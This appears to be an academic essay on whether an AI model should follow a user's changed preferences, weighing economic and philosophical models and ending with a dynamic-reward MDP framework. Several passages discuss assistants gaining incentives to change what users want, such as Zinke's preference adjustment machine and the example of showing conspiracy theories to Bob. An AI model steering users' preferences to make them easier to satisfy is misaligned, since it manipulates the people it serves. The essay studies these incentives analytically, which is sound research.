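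Bardi and colleagues looked for something similar in their students. They surveyed 107 people who were fairly sure they would study psychology or business but would not start for another 8 to 11 months. If committing to a subject strengthens the values that go with it, new students should have held those values more strongly than the applicants. The researchers found no significant difference. This is weak evidence against the effect, because the study compared different people and the applicants had already more or less decided.

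Even where choosing does change a preference, the change is not usually self-directed. Someone who chooses a toaster, for example, is not usually trying to become fonder of it.

### Fixed tastes and growing skill

Economists have long been wary of explaining behaviour by changes in taste, because such changes can explain anything. If people buy more of something, we can always say that they have come to like it more. *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977) proposes treating tastes as the same from year to year and from person to person, and explaining changes in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes instead. One of its main examples is music, since people who listen to a lot of it often come to want more.

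In their model, people do not get satisfaction directly from what they buy. They use goods, time and skill to produce the things they care about, such as music appreciation. A person's satisfaction, U, depends on appreciation, M, and everything else they produce, Z:

U = U(M, Z)

Appreciation depends on the time spent on music, t, and on a stock of skill and experience, S, which Stigler and Becker call music capital, a form of "consumption capital":

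M = M(t, S)

More capital makes each hour of listening more productive. The capital at time j comes from earlier appreciation and from education, E:

S at time j = h(M at time j−1, M at time j−2, …, E at time j)

The function U never changes. What changes is the cost of appreciation, which they call its shadow price because nobody pays it in a shop:

shadow price = w / MP − A

Here w is the value of an hour, MP is the extra appreciation one more hour would produce, and A is the value of the future time saved because listening today adds to the person's capital. As capital grows, MP rises and the price tends to fall. People then "buy" more appreciation, just as they would buy more apples if the price of apples fell.

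To apply this to Mira, we can give her separate capital for each genre and let an hour of listening produce appreciation equal to her capital in that genre. Say she starts with 2.4 for pop and 1 for jazz. Pop is then 1.4 ahead, which matches her choices in the first ten weeks. Suppose practice raises her jazz capital to 3.8. Jazz is now 1.4 ahead, which matches her choices since the project. A unit of appreciation from jazz used to take her an hour and now takes about 16 minutes, compared with 25 minutes from pop.

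The project is an investment. If every hour of practice adds 0.07 to her jazz capital, the project takes 40 hours. For the first 20 she gets less from jazz than she would have got from pop, and falls about 14 units behind. She makes this up over the next 20 hours, and after that each hour of jazz gives her 1.4 units more than pop would have. Practising is worth it if she expects to keep listening for long enough, which is why Stigler and Becker expect the incentive to build capital to weaken towards the end of life.

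On this account, Mira made no mistake in either period. Pop was the easier source of appreciation in week three, and jazz is now. An assistant that served her unchanging taste for appreciation would switch to jazz along with her.

The model does not easily explain Mira's wish to love jazz. She wanted to love jazz in particular, but a person who only wants appreciation would be just as happy to spend the 40 hours on pop, opera or cookery if any of those produced more of it. We could add "appreciation of jazz" to the list of things she has always wanted. But that would explain the project by assuming a taste for its result, and Stigler and Becker object to explanations that assume whatever taste is needed.

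Stigler and Becker apply the same reasoning to heroin, but with the effect reversed. The user produces "euphoria", and each dose reduces the capital that would make later doses effective. Euphoria therefore becomes more expensive with use, and the user produces less of it. If demand is inelastic, meaning that people cut back only a little when the price rises, they need more heroin to produce slightly less euphoria. Time spent listening to music, by contrast, grows only if demand is elastic, meaning that a fall in the price of appreciation leads to a large increase in it. They conclude that elasticity could be used to tell a harmful addiction from a beneficial one.

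This would give an assistant a behavioural test for two cases that look alike under Frankfurt's account. If prices rose, Mira should cut back a lot on jazz, whereas the contented addict would cut back very little on the drug. The test can easily give the wrong result, however. A devoted jazz lover might also pay almost any price for a ticket, and we would not usually call that devotion harmful. Stigler and Becker also hold that someone who uses heroin while correctly foreseeing its effects would be worse off if others stopped them. That follows if the addict's tastes never change, but it is much less convincing if the drug has altered what the addict wants by acting on the brain.

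### Choosing the outlook by which to judge

In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues (2021) model people who choose how their own preferences change. People do this by choosing a worldview, which is the outlook by which they judge their experiences. For example, someone who sees hard physical work as a source of pride might enjoy a day of it much more than if they saw it as drudgery. In each period, a person chooses their worldview for the next, knowing that they will then do whatever seems best under that worldview.

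They evaluate a possible future using both their present worldview and the one they would have by then:

(1 − λ) · U(new worldview, action) + λ · U(current worldview, action)

U is the satisfaction that an action gives when judged by a particular worldview. The parameter λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and measures inflexibility. When λ is close to 1, people judge the future almost entirely by their present worldview. When it is close to 0, they judge it mainly by the worldview they will have then. Bernheim and colleagues call the underlying trait mindset flexibility. λ describes how people weigh the two worldviews when they plan, but it doesn't determine how anyone else should weigh them on their behalf.

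Mira could see music as a pop lover does or as a jazz lover does. Suppose an evening of each genre gives her this much satisfaction:

| Outlook | Evening of pop | Evening of jazz |
|---|---|---|
| Pop lover's | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Jazz lover's | 2.0 | 3.4 |

The differences match her record again. If she stays a pop lover and plays pop, she gets 2.4 however flexible she is. If she becomes a jazz lover and plays jazz, her present evaluation of that future is

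(1 − λ) · 3.4 + λ · 1.0 = 3.4 − 2.4λ

This is more than 2.4 whenever λ is below about 0.42. With λ at 0.3, becoming a jazz lover scores 2.68, so she makes the change. With λ at 0.6, it scores 1.96, so she stays as she is, although she knows she would enjoy her evenings more as a jazz lover. Once she has changed, staying a jazz lover scores 3.4 and going back would score at most 2.4, so the change is permanent.

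The result depends on comparing satisfaction across outlooks, and we can't learn how to do that from Mira's nightly choices. If we add 1 to both numbers in the pop lover's row, she makes the same choices each evening under each outlook. But staying a pop lover now scores 3.4 and changing scores 3.4 − 1.4λ, so she is indifferent if λ is zero and otherwise never takes up jazz. Her decision to begin the project is therefore evidence that her listening record doesn't contain. It suggests that she expected life as a jazz lover to be better by some standard that covers both outlooks. A learner that models only her choice of tracks would ignore this evidence.

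The model leaves out practice. People always do what their current worldview favours, so nobody in it spends an evening on jazz while still preferring pop. It therefore describes Mira's middle weeks poorly. It fits better where a person can change their outlook largely by deciding to see things differently. In one application, Bernheim and colleagues add a fixed cost of changing worldview, so people adapt to large gains and losses but not to small ones. This cost could represent Mira's effort, but it would not explain why practising jazz changes her.

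Bernheim and colleagues prove that if someone is barred from an activity for long enough, they will adopt the worldview that suits the alternative and keep it after the ban ends. A tax or subsidy that dictates the choice for as long has the same effect. If the person doesn't know when the ban will end, they may adapt in stages. In that case, they will go back to their old outlook only if the ban ends before they pass a certain point.

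This is a plausible account of the would-be student who cannot afford university. If the fees disappear within a year, the student may again want to go. If they disappear after ten years, the student may have settled into the outlook that university is a waste of time. In the model, the student chooses that outlook, and the choice is good by the student's own standards. But a preference can be "chosen" in this theory and still fail Christman's and Colburn's tests, because the same equation covers people who adapt knowingly and people who do not.

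The theory also covers people who can choose how flexible to be. In the version where one worldview gives more satisfaction whatever the person does, people drift towards it in steps. Those who want to slow this drift, so that they can keep acting on their old outlook for longer, make themselves as inflexible as possible. A preference learner might take this rigidity as a sign of a deep and stable preference, when the person adopted it because the preference was at risk.

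### When different reasons begin to matter

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List explain preferences by the reasons behind them. In their model, published in 2013, every option has a number of properties, but only some of these motivate a given person at a given time. Call the set of motivating properties M, and let x(M) be the motivating properties that option x has. Then

x is at least as good as y exactly when x(M) weighs at least as much as y(M)

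The rule for weighing sets of properties against each other stays fixed. A preference changes when a property enters or leaves M.

In week three, catchiness may have been the only feature of music Mira cared about, and pop had more of it than most jazz. Practice taught her to care about improvisation too. Her fixed rule gives improvisation more weight than catchiness, so she now prefers jazz. The recordings did not change, and she need not have been wrong about any fact. She may have known all along that jazz musicians improvise.

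Dietrich and List show that, given some conditions on which sets of properties can motivate the person, preferences fit this pattern if they satisfy two requirements. The person must be indifferent between options that have the same motivating properties. And when a new property begins to motivate them, their preference between two options that both lack it must not change. An assistant could check the second requirement. If improvisation is the only new motivating property, Mira should still rank her pop songs as she did in the spring, and the assistant can keep those estimates. If her ranking of pop songs has changed as well, something else about her motivation must have changed.

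The fixed weighing rule is also a limitation. Suppose Mira always cared about both catchiness and improvisation, but improvisation has gradually come to matter more to her. The set M is the same before and after, so the model implies that her preferences haven't changed. We could describe the properties more finely until a new one appears in M, but we would be doing so only to save the theory. The model also doesn't explain why a property starts to motivate someone. Practice, a persuasive friend and the brainwashers who changed Beth could all produce the same change in M.

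### Whether the stable part is a true preference

Each of these models explains change by holding something else constant. In Stigler and Becker's model, the constant is the taste for appreciation. In Bernheim and colleagues' model, it is the set of possible worldviews, the satisfaction each would give and, in the basic version, the person's flexibility. In Dietrich and List's model, it is the rule for weighing properties. The corruption view also needs a constant, and one of these might do.

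Stigler and Becker write that their thesis of stable tastes cannot be proved directly, and that we should judge it by how useful it is compared with the alternative. An economist may find it very useful for predicting how concert attendance responds to prices, but that is no reason to think that a fixed taste for music appreciation has authority over what Mira says she wants. They also assume that tastes hardly differ from person to person, so the fixed taste would not be particular to her.

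With enough ingenuity, we can nearly always find a stable preference by describing the options in more detail and treating each apparent change in preference as a change in price, skill or information. Dietrich and List object that the person must then have beliefs and preferences about a far larger set of finely described options, which is implausible for a human mind. This added complexity offsets the simplicity gained by keeping preferences fixed, so it might be simpler to say that Mira came to like jazz.

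The constant in Dietrich and List's model is closer to being psychological, but it includes comparisons Mira had never made. Before she cared about improvisation, the rule already ranked it above catchiness. At most, she was disposed to prefer jazz if improvisation ever came to matter to her. She presumably had many such dispositions, including some towards genres she will never hear, and they can't all be what she truly wanted in week three. The possible worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences raise the same difficulty, because Mira has not adopted most of them. They describe the people she could become and how satisfied each would be.

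Even if we accept one of these constants as a true preference, it doesn't favour pop. The taste for appreciation now favours jazz, as do the weighing rule, once improvisation matters to her, and the jazz lover's worldview. Only a constant preference for pop itself would justify continuing to serve pop, and none of the three models contains one. The idea of a stable core is therefore separate from the corruption view, although a learner with a single reward function for genres conflates them.

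The models make different predictions. If Mira became a more skilled listener, her love of jazz should fade when she stops listening, and she should also enjoy other music that rewards the same kind of attention. If her outlook changed, her love of jazz might survive a long break. If a new reason came to matter to her, she should also be drawn to improvisation elsewhere, perhaps in comedy or theatre. These predictions are loose, and Mira may well have changed in all three ways. But they give the assistant something to test besides the share of jazz in her weekly listening.

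### Asking whether people identify with the change

Ferreira argues in *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences?* that when Mira's choices reverse, an economist should find out whether she identifies with the change before calling either set of choices a mistake. Identifying with the change means roughly that she endorses it or wants to be moved by the new preference. A preference that someone identifies with is a reflexive preference. Choices that follow from one are not mistakes, even if they are inconsistent with the person's earlier choices. Ferreira also notes that a consistent ranking can change over time, even on Daniel Hausman's demanding account, where a preference reflects everything a person considers relevant.

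Ferreira distinguishes two kinds of inconsistency, which the question would help us tell apart. A conflicted person goes back and forth between several preferences, perhaps because they have different roles or goals. An evolving person has one preference at a time, which changes with experience. In the middle of her project Mira is conflicted, and if we ask about the evening she gave in and played pop, she might well disown it. By the end she has evolved and stands by the result. If the project were slower, her listening record might show a similar mix of genres at both stages, but her answers would be different.

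The proposal uses such answers to refine the rankings economists already draw from choices. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion leaves pop and jazz unranked. If Mira identifies with the change, an analyst could give priority to her later choices and rank jazz higher for her now. If she disowns it because she found out the music service had been steering her, the analyst could leave the genres unranked or go back to her earlier choices. The analyst needs only her answer to a question she can understand, not a theory of her true self or an ideal version of her.

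The answer can mislead, however, because the contented addict would also say yes, and the change itself may have produced the approval. In the coaching trials, Stieger and colleagues had people state which trait they wanted to change, and in which direction, before the coaching began. An assistant could partly address the problem by keeping a similar record, asking Mira what she hopes for at the start and whether she still stands by it at the end. If the two answers agreed, that would be much better evidence than later approval alone, because she gave the first answer before the change could influence it.

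Even then, Mira could endorse loving jazz without having come to love it. Participants in the PEACH trial reported larger changes than their friends saw, and someone proud of a project has reason to overrate its success.

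## The arguments for and against treating chosen change as corruption

Suppose Mira stated her aim before the project, nobody steered her, and she still stands by the result and chooses accordingly. The facts are about as clear as an assistant can expect, but the corruption view and the respect view still imply different responses to them. Each view rests on several arguments, each with a premise that opponents can reject.

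### Assistance needs a fixed standard

One argument for the corruption view starts from what it means to help someone:

1. An assistant can succeed or fail only by some standard.
2. If the standard changes while the assistant is working, nobody can tell success from failure.
3. The standard must therefore stay fixed at the preferences the person had when the assistance began.
4. Mira preferred pop at that time, so an assistant that switches to jazz is failing her.

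Economists have a similar reason for wanting preferences to be stable. In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) imagines Jane, who at 10:00 strongly prefers pasta to chicken for her evening meal and at 10:30 strongly prefers chicken. Unless something explains why the meals' value to her would change in that half-hour, it is hard to accept that either preference expresses her values. The philosopher David Gauthier therefore requires preferences to be stable under experience and reflection.

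Mira can give the explanation that Jane lacks, because she can now follow music that she couldn't before. Her love of jazz also fits Gauthier's requirement, since it has lasted through further listening and thought. If anything, her preference for pop fails the requirement, because it didn't last as she gained experience.

Premise 2 is the weak point, because a rule can stay the same while what satisfies it changes. Under the fixed rule "play what Mira wants at the time," we can judge the week-three playlist by her preference for pop and tonight's by her preference for jazz. The argument has more force when one decision affects her both before and after the change, such as buying a two-year concert subscription in week three. But even if that decision needs a single standard, the argument doesn't establish that it must be the earliest one. If Mira had installed the assistant a year later,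 the same reasoning would have fixed the standard at jazz.

### Protecting earlier commitments

People sometimes want protection from their own later preferences. Pettigrew's social-media case, in which someone at work wants a five-minute break online, has this structure:

| Time | Ranking if the person logs on | Ranking if they stay off |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 | 5 minutes, none, 30 minutes | 5 minutes, none, 30 minutes |
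| 1:05 | 30 minutes, 5 minutes, none | 5 minutes, none, 30 minutes |
| 1:31 | 5 minutes, none, 30 minutes | 5 minutes, none, 30 minutes |

Someone who always does what they want at that moment will log on at 1:00 and stay on at 1:05. They end up with 30 minutes online, which they ranked last at 1:00 and rank last again at 1:31. If they foresee this, they can stay off, but that is only their second choice. They can do better by binding themselves, which means removing an option in advance. For example, at 12:59 they can install an app that logs them off after five minutes. As long as five minutes online is still better than staying off after accounting for the cost of the app, they get nearly what they wanted most.

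A defender of the corruption view could extend this to Mira:

1. The person at 1:00 deserves protection from what they will want at 1:05.
2. An assistant can provide it by limiting what they can do at 1:05.
3. Mira in week three is in the same position towards her later self.
4. An assistant should therefore protect her preference for pop from her later preference for jazz.

Premise 3 is false because the temptation in the social-media case passes within half an hour, while Mira's preference doesn't change back. The person in that case also chose the app, but Mira never asked anyone to preserve her taste for pop. She committed to learning to love jazz. If earlier commitments deserve protection, the assistant has a reason to protect that project on the evenings when she is tired, which is the opposite of what the corruption view requires.

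Some people want protection from a lasting change in their preferences. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, describes Fernando, who can sign an irreversible agreement to donate 10% of his pension to effective charities. He wants to sign now but expects to want the money back when he retires. In the published version of the case, he will want to spend it on portraits of himself and his pets. It may seem that he should sign.

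*Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri, 2022) reverses the example. Fernanda wants the portraits now and expects to prefer charity when she retires. If earlier preferences deserved protection simply for being earlier, she would have as good a reason as Fernando to bind herself. That is hard to believe, so we probably sympathize with Fernando because we think charity is the better use of the money. Fernando also dislikes how he expects his values to change, whereas people who set out to change have no such objection for an assistant to protect.

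Binding has a drawback even when it is justified. Many theorists of autonomy hold that removing an option makes someone less autonomous, especially if they would have chosen it. According to Pettigrew, the app may therefore reduce the autonomy of the self at 1:05, although we can still call the whole person autonomous.

### Making a person easier to please

Another argument for the corruption view is about the assistant's incentives. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, points out that we can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. If Ann has a banana and wants an apple, a helper can fetch her an apple or get her to prefer bananas. This suggests the following argument:

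1. An assistant that gives later preferences full authority succeeds whenever it satisfies the preferences a person ends up with.
2. Changing what people want is often easier than getting it for them.
3. Such an assistant therefore has an incentive to make people easier to please.
4. The only way to remove the incentive is to disregard preferences that have changed.

Zinke takes the reasoning to its limit with a "preference adjustment machine", which deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives them strong preferences for whatever is already true. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, Ann will passionately want it to be even. Everyone connected to the machine has all their preferences satisfied, although nothing else in the world has changed. A higher-order preference, such as a wish that nobody interfere with her tastes, would not protect Ann, because the machine can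 delete it first.

The first three premises are difficult to reject, and Carroll and colleagues formally derive such incentives for AI systems that can influence their users. Premise 4 goes too far, because an assistant could disregard the changes it caused and accept those it didn't. If Mira made herself love jazz, the assistant did not succeed by lowering her standards. In practice, the assistant's influence may be hard to separate from hers, since it chose some of the music she heard. That is a reason to examine its influence, but not to discount every change.

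Zinke considers a rule that would exclude the machine. Under this rule, we satisfy the preferences people actually have and change them only if satisfying them is impossible. A parent could still encourage a daughter with a terrible voice to take up painting instead of hoping to be a pop star. But someone who cares only about the total amount of satisfied preferences has no reason to adopt the rule. As Zinke notes, its justification seems to lie in autonomy, or in people shaping their own preferences. A defender of the corruption view who rejects the machine for this reason has accepted a value that also supports Mira, since she shaped her own love of jazz.

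### The liberty to become someone else

The economist James Buchanan made one of the best-known statements of the respect view in his essay "Natural and Artifactual Man", from the late 1970s. *Buchanan on Becoming* (2011), a post on the economics blog Cafe Hayek, quotes a passage that reads like a reply to Stigler and Becker's theory of music capital. Buchanan thinks the metaphor of capital is misplaced when people spend time and money on knowledge. He sees them as becoming different people, who must have different utility functions, rather than investing so that the same person can enjoy a larger income later.

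Buchanan concludes that "Man wants liberty to become the man he wants to become", and wants it precisely because he does not yet know who that will be. The Foundation for Economic Education's page *Liberty and Individual Potential* (1995) includes a further line in which Buchanan denies that people want liberty in order to maximise their utility. For an assistant, the argument would run as follows:

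1. People want liberty so that they can become someone they are not yet.
2. They don't know in advance who that will be, so their present preferences can't reveal it.
3. An assistant that holds them to their recorded preferences takes away some of this liberty.
4. It should therefore accept their new preferences.

If premise 2 is right, even a perfect analysis of Mira's first ten weeks would not have revealed a preference for jazz. Buchanan goes further, holding that individuals have no well-defined objectives independent of their choices. This is hard to accept in the case of thirst, but more plausible for musical taste.

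Premise 3 is more doubtful. Mira can learn to love jazz while her assistant keeps suggesting pop, just as she could if the nearest record shop sold little else. Her freedom to change does not give her a right to other people's help. The premise is more plausible when the assistant controls more of what she hears. It clearly interferes if it replaces the jazz she asks for with pop, but not if it only makes a suggestion she can quickly skip.

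The argument also needs a way to exclude changes that just happen to people. In a passage from the same essay, reproduced in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2017), Buchanan objects that explaining choices by genes or social environment removes freedom and responsibility. We might use this to exclude the contented addict, since the drug explains the craving. But Mira's surroundings also partly explain her project, so the argument still depends on tests for whether a change is a person's own.

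### The claim of the past

The respect view can also challenge its opponents to explain why an old preference should have any authority:

1. To keep playing pop, the assistant must let Mira's past preference overrule her present one.
2. A past preference should overrule a present one only if something justifies it.
3. Coming first is not a justification.
4. Nothing else justifies it in Mira's case.
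5. The assistant should therefore follow her present preference.

Pettigrew raises a similar challenge for resolute choice, a theory on which people choose the plan that best satisfies their current preferences and then follow it exactly. The theory works well in the social-media case, where the plan is to log on and leave after five minutes. But someone who made a plan for their whole life at twenty would still have to follow it at sixty, and could never rationally act on a new preference. Pettigrew sees no reason why a person's past should bind them so tightly.

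Premise 4 is the one to check in each case. Pettigrew describes Blandine, who wanted for years to be in a band but now wants to study particle physics. On the same day, friends invite her to join their new band and a university offers her a place. Few of us would tell her to join the band for the sake of the person she used to be. But Burri reports that Pettigrew gives weight to the values of past selves when we are now benefiting from their sacrifices. If Blandine can afford university only because she spent years saving for a recording studio, she might owe her earlier self something, such as continuing to play at weekends. Mira made no such sacrifice for her preference for pop.

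But defenders of the respect view cannot dismiss the past entirely. When Mira is halfway through her project and wants pop for an evening, the main reason to play jazz is a decision she made weeks ago. If past decisions had no authority, the assistant would have to play pop, and might keep playing it until the project failed. A better position is that a past decision keeps some authority while the person still stands by it. Mira still stands by her project when she is tired, but after the project she no longer prefers pop.

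### Owning choices without a single ranking

The corruption view gains some of its appeal from the thought that a person needs one consistent set of preferences to be one person. Sugden challenges this with an example about Joe, whose attitude to risk depends on his mood. Joe can pay £11 for a lottery ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning £1,000. Later he can sell it back for £9. When he is unhappy he likes risk and thinks the ticket is worth more than £11, and when he is happy he thinks it is worth less than £9. He starts out unhappy, and there is a 50% chance that he will be happy when he can sell. The outcomes are worth this much to him:

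| Outcome | When unhappy | When happy |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't buy | 0 | 0 |
| Buys and sells | −1 | −1 |
| Buys and keeps | 2 | −2 |

If he is free to choose, Joe buys the ticket, then keeps it if he is still unhappy and sells it if he is happy. Selling loses him £2 for nothing, which he regards as a loss in either mood. We could prevent this by banning him from selling or from buying. The expected value of each arrangement depends on which mood we use to judge it:

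| Arrangement | Judged when unhappy | Judged when happy |
|---|---|---|
| Free to buy and sell | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Cannot sell | 2 | −2 |
| Cannot buy | 0 | 0 |

Joe doesn't favour being left free in either mood. Averaging his preferences across the two moods doesn't support leaving him free either, whatever weights we use. With equal weights, for example, freedom scores −0.5 and each ban scores 0. His higher-order preferences don't support it either, because if he identifies with one mood, he must disown what he does in the other.

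Sugden nevertheless thinks that Joe can reasonably value his freedom most. The continuing Joe is Joe as he is over time, who wanted to buy when he bought and wanted to sell when he sold. He values the opportunity to act on his preferences when he has them. Sugden (2007), in *The value of opportunities over time when preferences are unstable*, generalises the result: such opportunities have positive value even when a series of reasonable choices leads to a certain loss.

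Sugden calls someone who takes this attitude to their past and future choices a responsible agent. Applied to Mira, the argument is:

1. A person can own all their choices over time without having a single ranking behind them.
2. What such a person values is the opportunity to act on their preferences as they arise.
3. An assistant that corrects their present preferences to match earlier ones removes some of these opportunities.
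4. It should therefore serve their present preferences.

Sugden (2018), in *Paternalism and Entrepreneurship*, describes the continuing person as a series of selves, each responsible for the decisions of its own time. In one example, someone plans on Friday to spend Saturday gardening, then wakes to sunshine and goes to the seaside. A café owner there has seen the forecast and bought extra crab to meet what customers will want when they arrive, even though some had planned to be elsewhere. An assistant could similarly have jazz ready for Mira before her record shows she prefers it.

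The economist Christian Schubert objects to premise 2, arguing that people also want to develop themselves by limiting their future choices. Sugden, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, replies that responsible agents can develop themselves without such limits. They may have chosen to cultivate their future preferences, and endorsing those preferences in advance just means leaving future decisions to their future selves. Sugden accepts that some people do want constraints, for instance against harmful and addictive products, but considers these cases exceptional. In an earlier paper, Sugden suggests that when a person disavows a preference, a choice based on it should be treated as if someone else had made it. An assistant would then have to find out which preferences its user disavows.

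Sugden's argument shows that a change in preference need not be an error. But unlike the respect view, it gives no special authority to preferences that people have developed deliberately. It supports playing pop on a tired evening as much as playing jazz after the project, and it would apply equally to Mira if her tastes had simply wandered. It also concerns public policy and the opportunities people should have, so it doesn't settle which genre an assistant should play first when both are within easy reach.

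### Obstruction as a harm

These arguments leave open how bad it would be for an assistant to discount a chosen change by mistake. Ammann argues that obstructing legitimate change is a harm in itself:

1. People's freedom to shape their own values matters morally.
2. An assistant that optimises for a fixed description of someone's values makes those values harder to revise.
3. It therefore harms people who would otherwise have changed in legitimate ways, even if it serves their present preferences well.

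Ammann supports the first premise with the example of a society that systematically or arbitrarily stops people from pursuing values they hope to acquire. We would call such a society authoritarian even if it satisfied people's existing preferences. The second premise draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of value collapse. When people express a value as a score, they pay more attention to what the score measures and may stop noticing the rest. For example, students who concentrate on their grade average can neglect curiosity. Ammann expects AI systems to strengthen this effect because they optimise harder and reach more areas of life.

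One of Pettigrew's characters, Giang, shows how this could happen without any single bad recommendation. Giang values seriousness and considers joking a waste of time, but he would like to value frivolity a little more, and he is confident that he would if he spent more time with his friend Gail. Suppose an assistant plans his evenings by ranking activities according to his present preferences. Every week it recommends something more serious than seeing Gail. Each suggestion fits his present preferences, but together they keep him from changing in the way he wants.

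How far premise 2 holds depends on the assistant. Giang can still phone Gail, and an assistant that sometimes suggests unfamiliar activities might help him change. Ammann claims only that attention tends to narrow. The argument also applies only to legitimate changes, so it can't show that Mira's change is legitimate. A defender of the corruption view could agree that obstructing legitimate change is harmful but deny that the assistant has obstructed any. The argument does show that ignoring changed preferences is not automatically the safe option, because it harms people if their changes were legitimate.

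### Why neither the earlier nor the later verdict wins by default

We can't always side with a person's earlier preferences or always with their later ones, as Pettigrew's adoption example shows. His prospective parent now prefers a life of friends and volunteering, but after adopting a child would prefer raising one. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit calls choices that change people in this way big decisions. L. A. Paul calls the experiences transformative, and adds that people can't know what such an experience is like until they have had it.

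If the earlier self's judgement always took priority, nobody who was content without children would have a reason to adopt, and a parent's later preference for family life would be ignored. The earlier self would also be judging a life that, if Paul is right, they cannot properly imagine.

Always following the later verdict has equally strange results. Pettigrew supposes that the government uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to covertly pressure the person into adopting a child. When the person finds out, they are glad, because they now love their child more than anything. This meets Thaler and Sunstein's standard for nudges, that people should be better off "as judged by themselves". But Pettigrew, discussing work by Paul and Sunstein, explains that people in such cases may approve of the nudge only because it changed their values.

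Two more of Pettigrew's cases involve no manipulation. Deborah has a virus that would give a child she conceived now an extremely high chance of aggressive cancer around the age of forty. Waiting three months would remove the risk. If she doesn't wait, she will probably come to love that particular child so much that she would not have wanted any other. Her future gladness seems a poor reason not to wait. Cheragh is deciding whether to write a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would wish she hadn't bothered, but if she doesn't write it, she will wish she had.

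Mira's case is easier because she wanted the change beforehand and approved of it afterwards. Her love of jazz has a better claim than her old preference for pop because she wanted it, worked for it and continued to endorse it, not because it came later.

### A weighted average of selves

If neither verdict wins by default, we could give weight to both. Pettigrew proposes treating a person as a group of past, present and future selves, and making decisions using a weighted average of their utilities:

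U(option) = w₁ · U₁(option) + w₂ · U₂(option) + …

Each U is how much one self values the option, and the weights, w, add up to 1. A future self's values may depend on which option the person chooses. To keep an example small, we can leave out past selves and invent some numbers for the adoption case:

| Self | Adopting | Not adopting |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 4 | 7 |
| Future, given that choice | 9 | 7 |

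With a weight of 0.6 on the present self and 0.4 on the future self, adopting scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 9 = 6. Not adopting scores 7, so the person should not adopt. With weights of 0.3 and 0.7, adopting scores 7.5 and not adopting still scores 7, so the person should adopt. The answer changes when the present self's weight falls below 0.4. Bernheim and colleagues use a similar formula to describe how people actually weigh their present and future outlooks, while Pettigrew asks how they should.

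The corruption view gives all the weight in the average to Mira's past self, and the respect view gives it all to her present self. After the project, her past self values jazz 1.4 less than pop and her present self values it 1.4 more, so equal weights make her indifferent between the two. A learner with a single reward function also infers indifference when half of its data comes from each period, because it in effect averages her selves, weighted by how much data each produced.

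The method, like the theory of chosen preferences, depends on comparing satisfaction across outlooks, and the 9 in the example might only reflect that parents speak more emphatically about what they value. Paul also doubts that people can predict how much they would value a transformative experience. Pettigrew responds that the person can treat this as one more uncertainty and assign probabilities to the different values parenthood might have for them. Other parents' reports can inform those probabilities, although people may disagree about how closely the person resembles those parents.

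Burri mainly objects that rationality places almost no limits on the weights beyond requiring them to add up to 1, so Fernando can justify either decision about his pension by choosing suitable weights. Pettigrew suggests giving more weight to selves who share more of our present memories and values, partly so that people do not feel alienated from their own decisions. But that would encourage Fernanda to spend her pension on portraits. Burri accepts that the theory allows us to add a rule favouring morally better values, but that rule would then mostly determine the decision, and the average would add little guidance.

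In Sugden's lottery example, no set of weights made it best to leave Joe free, so an average of this kind cannot capture the value he places on deciding for himself when the time comes. An assistant that calculated the perfect average for Mira but never let her override it would still deny her that choice, which she might reasonably want.

### A change can be uncorrupted and still be bad for the person

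If Mira's new preference is not corrupt, it is genuinely hers and should guide what the assistant plays, even if the change wasn't good for her. Suppose her friends all love pop, and she sees less of them once she stops going to pop concerts. Her love of jazz could be entirely her own and still leave her lonelier. Conversely, the parent whom the government manipulated into adopting might have a better life as a result, but the manipulation would still be unacceptable.

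We also can't judge whether a change was good by how many preferences the person satisfies afterwards. Zinke cites a thought experiment in which the philosopher Derek Parfit offers to inject someone with an addictive drug and supply it for the rest of their life. They will wake every morning with an intense desire for another dose and satisfy it at once. Their life will contain many more satisfied desires, but few of us would say it has improved.

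Thoma explains how we can defer to what people want without claiming that it is good for them. We may value their autonomy, or doubt that we can know what is good for someone else. Either reason would allow the assistant to play jazz for Mira without deciding whether jazz has improved her life. If it notices that she has stopped seeing her friends, it can mention this and still treat her love of jazz as genuine.

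## Which preferences an assistant optimises when a person changes

To build either view into Mira's assistant, its designers would have to express that view as an objective, a quantity that training maximises. Carroll and colleagues developed the Dynamic Reward MDP (DR-MDP) to compare objectives when a person's reward function can change and the assistant can influence it. They compared eight and found that each either encourages influence the person may not want or makes the assistant so cautious that it can often do nothing useful.

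### A reward function that can change

An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a system that acts step by step. At each step the system takes an action, receives a reward and moves to a new state of the world. A DR-MDP adds the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), which covers anything that affects how they would score the assistant's actions, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model has five parts:

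- the possible states of the world;
- the possible cognitive states of the person;
- the actions the assistant can take;
- a reward function for each cognitive state;
- a rule that gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person, given the current ones and the assistant's action.

We write R(θ, t) for the score that the reward function of cognitive state θ gives to what happens at step t. We can apply any state's reward function to any step, so the model can represent what Mira, as a pop lover, thinks of a jazz evening she will hear after her taste has changed.

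A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In an ordinary MDP, the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. In a DR-MDP, different reward functions can favour different policies. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous if no single policy maximises the expected value of

Σ R(θ, t)

for every cognitive state θ that the person could reach. The symbol Σ means adding up all the steps the assistant plans for, and the number of those steps is its horizon, H.

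Carroll and colleagues define each of these reward functions as whatever the best available learning method would infer from the person in a given cognitive state, and they don't treat it as the person's true preferences. They doubt anyone could do better in practice, because recovering a single true reward function would take either a perfect model of human error or a person in an ideal state of mind.

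### Real-time reward and the conspiracy theorist

In their main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and doing nothing returns him to his original outlook. The two outlooks score the system's actions like this:

| Bob's outlook | System does nothing | System shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
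| Original | +10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

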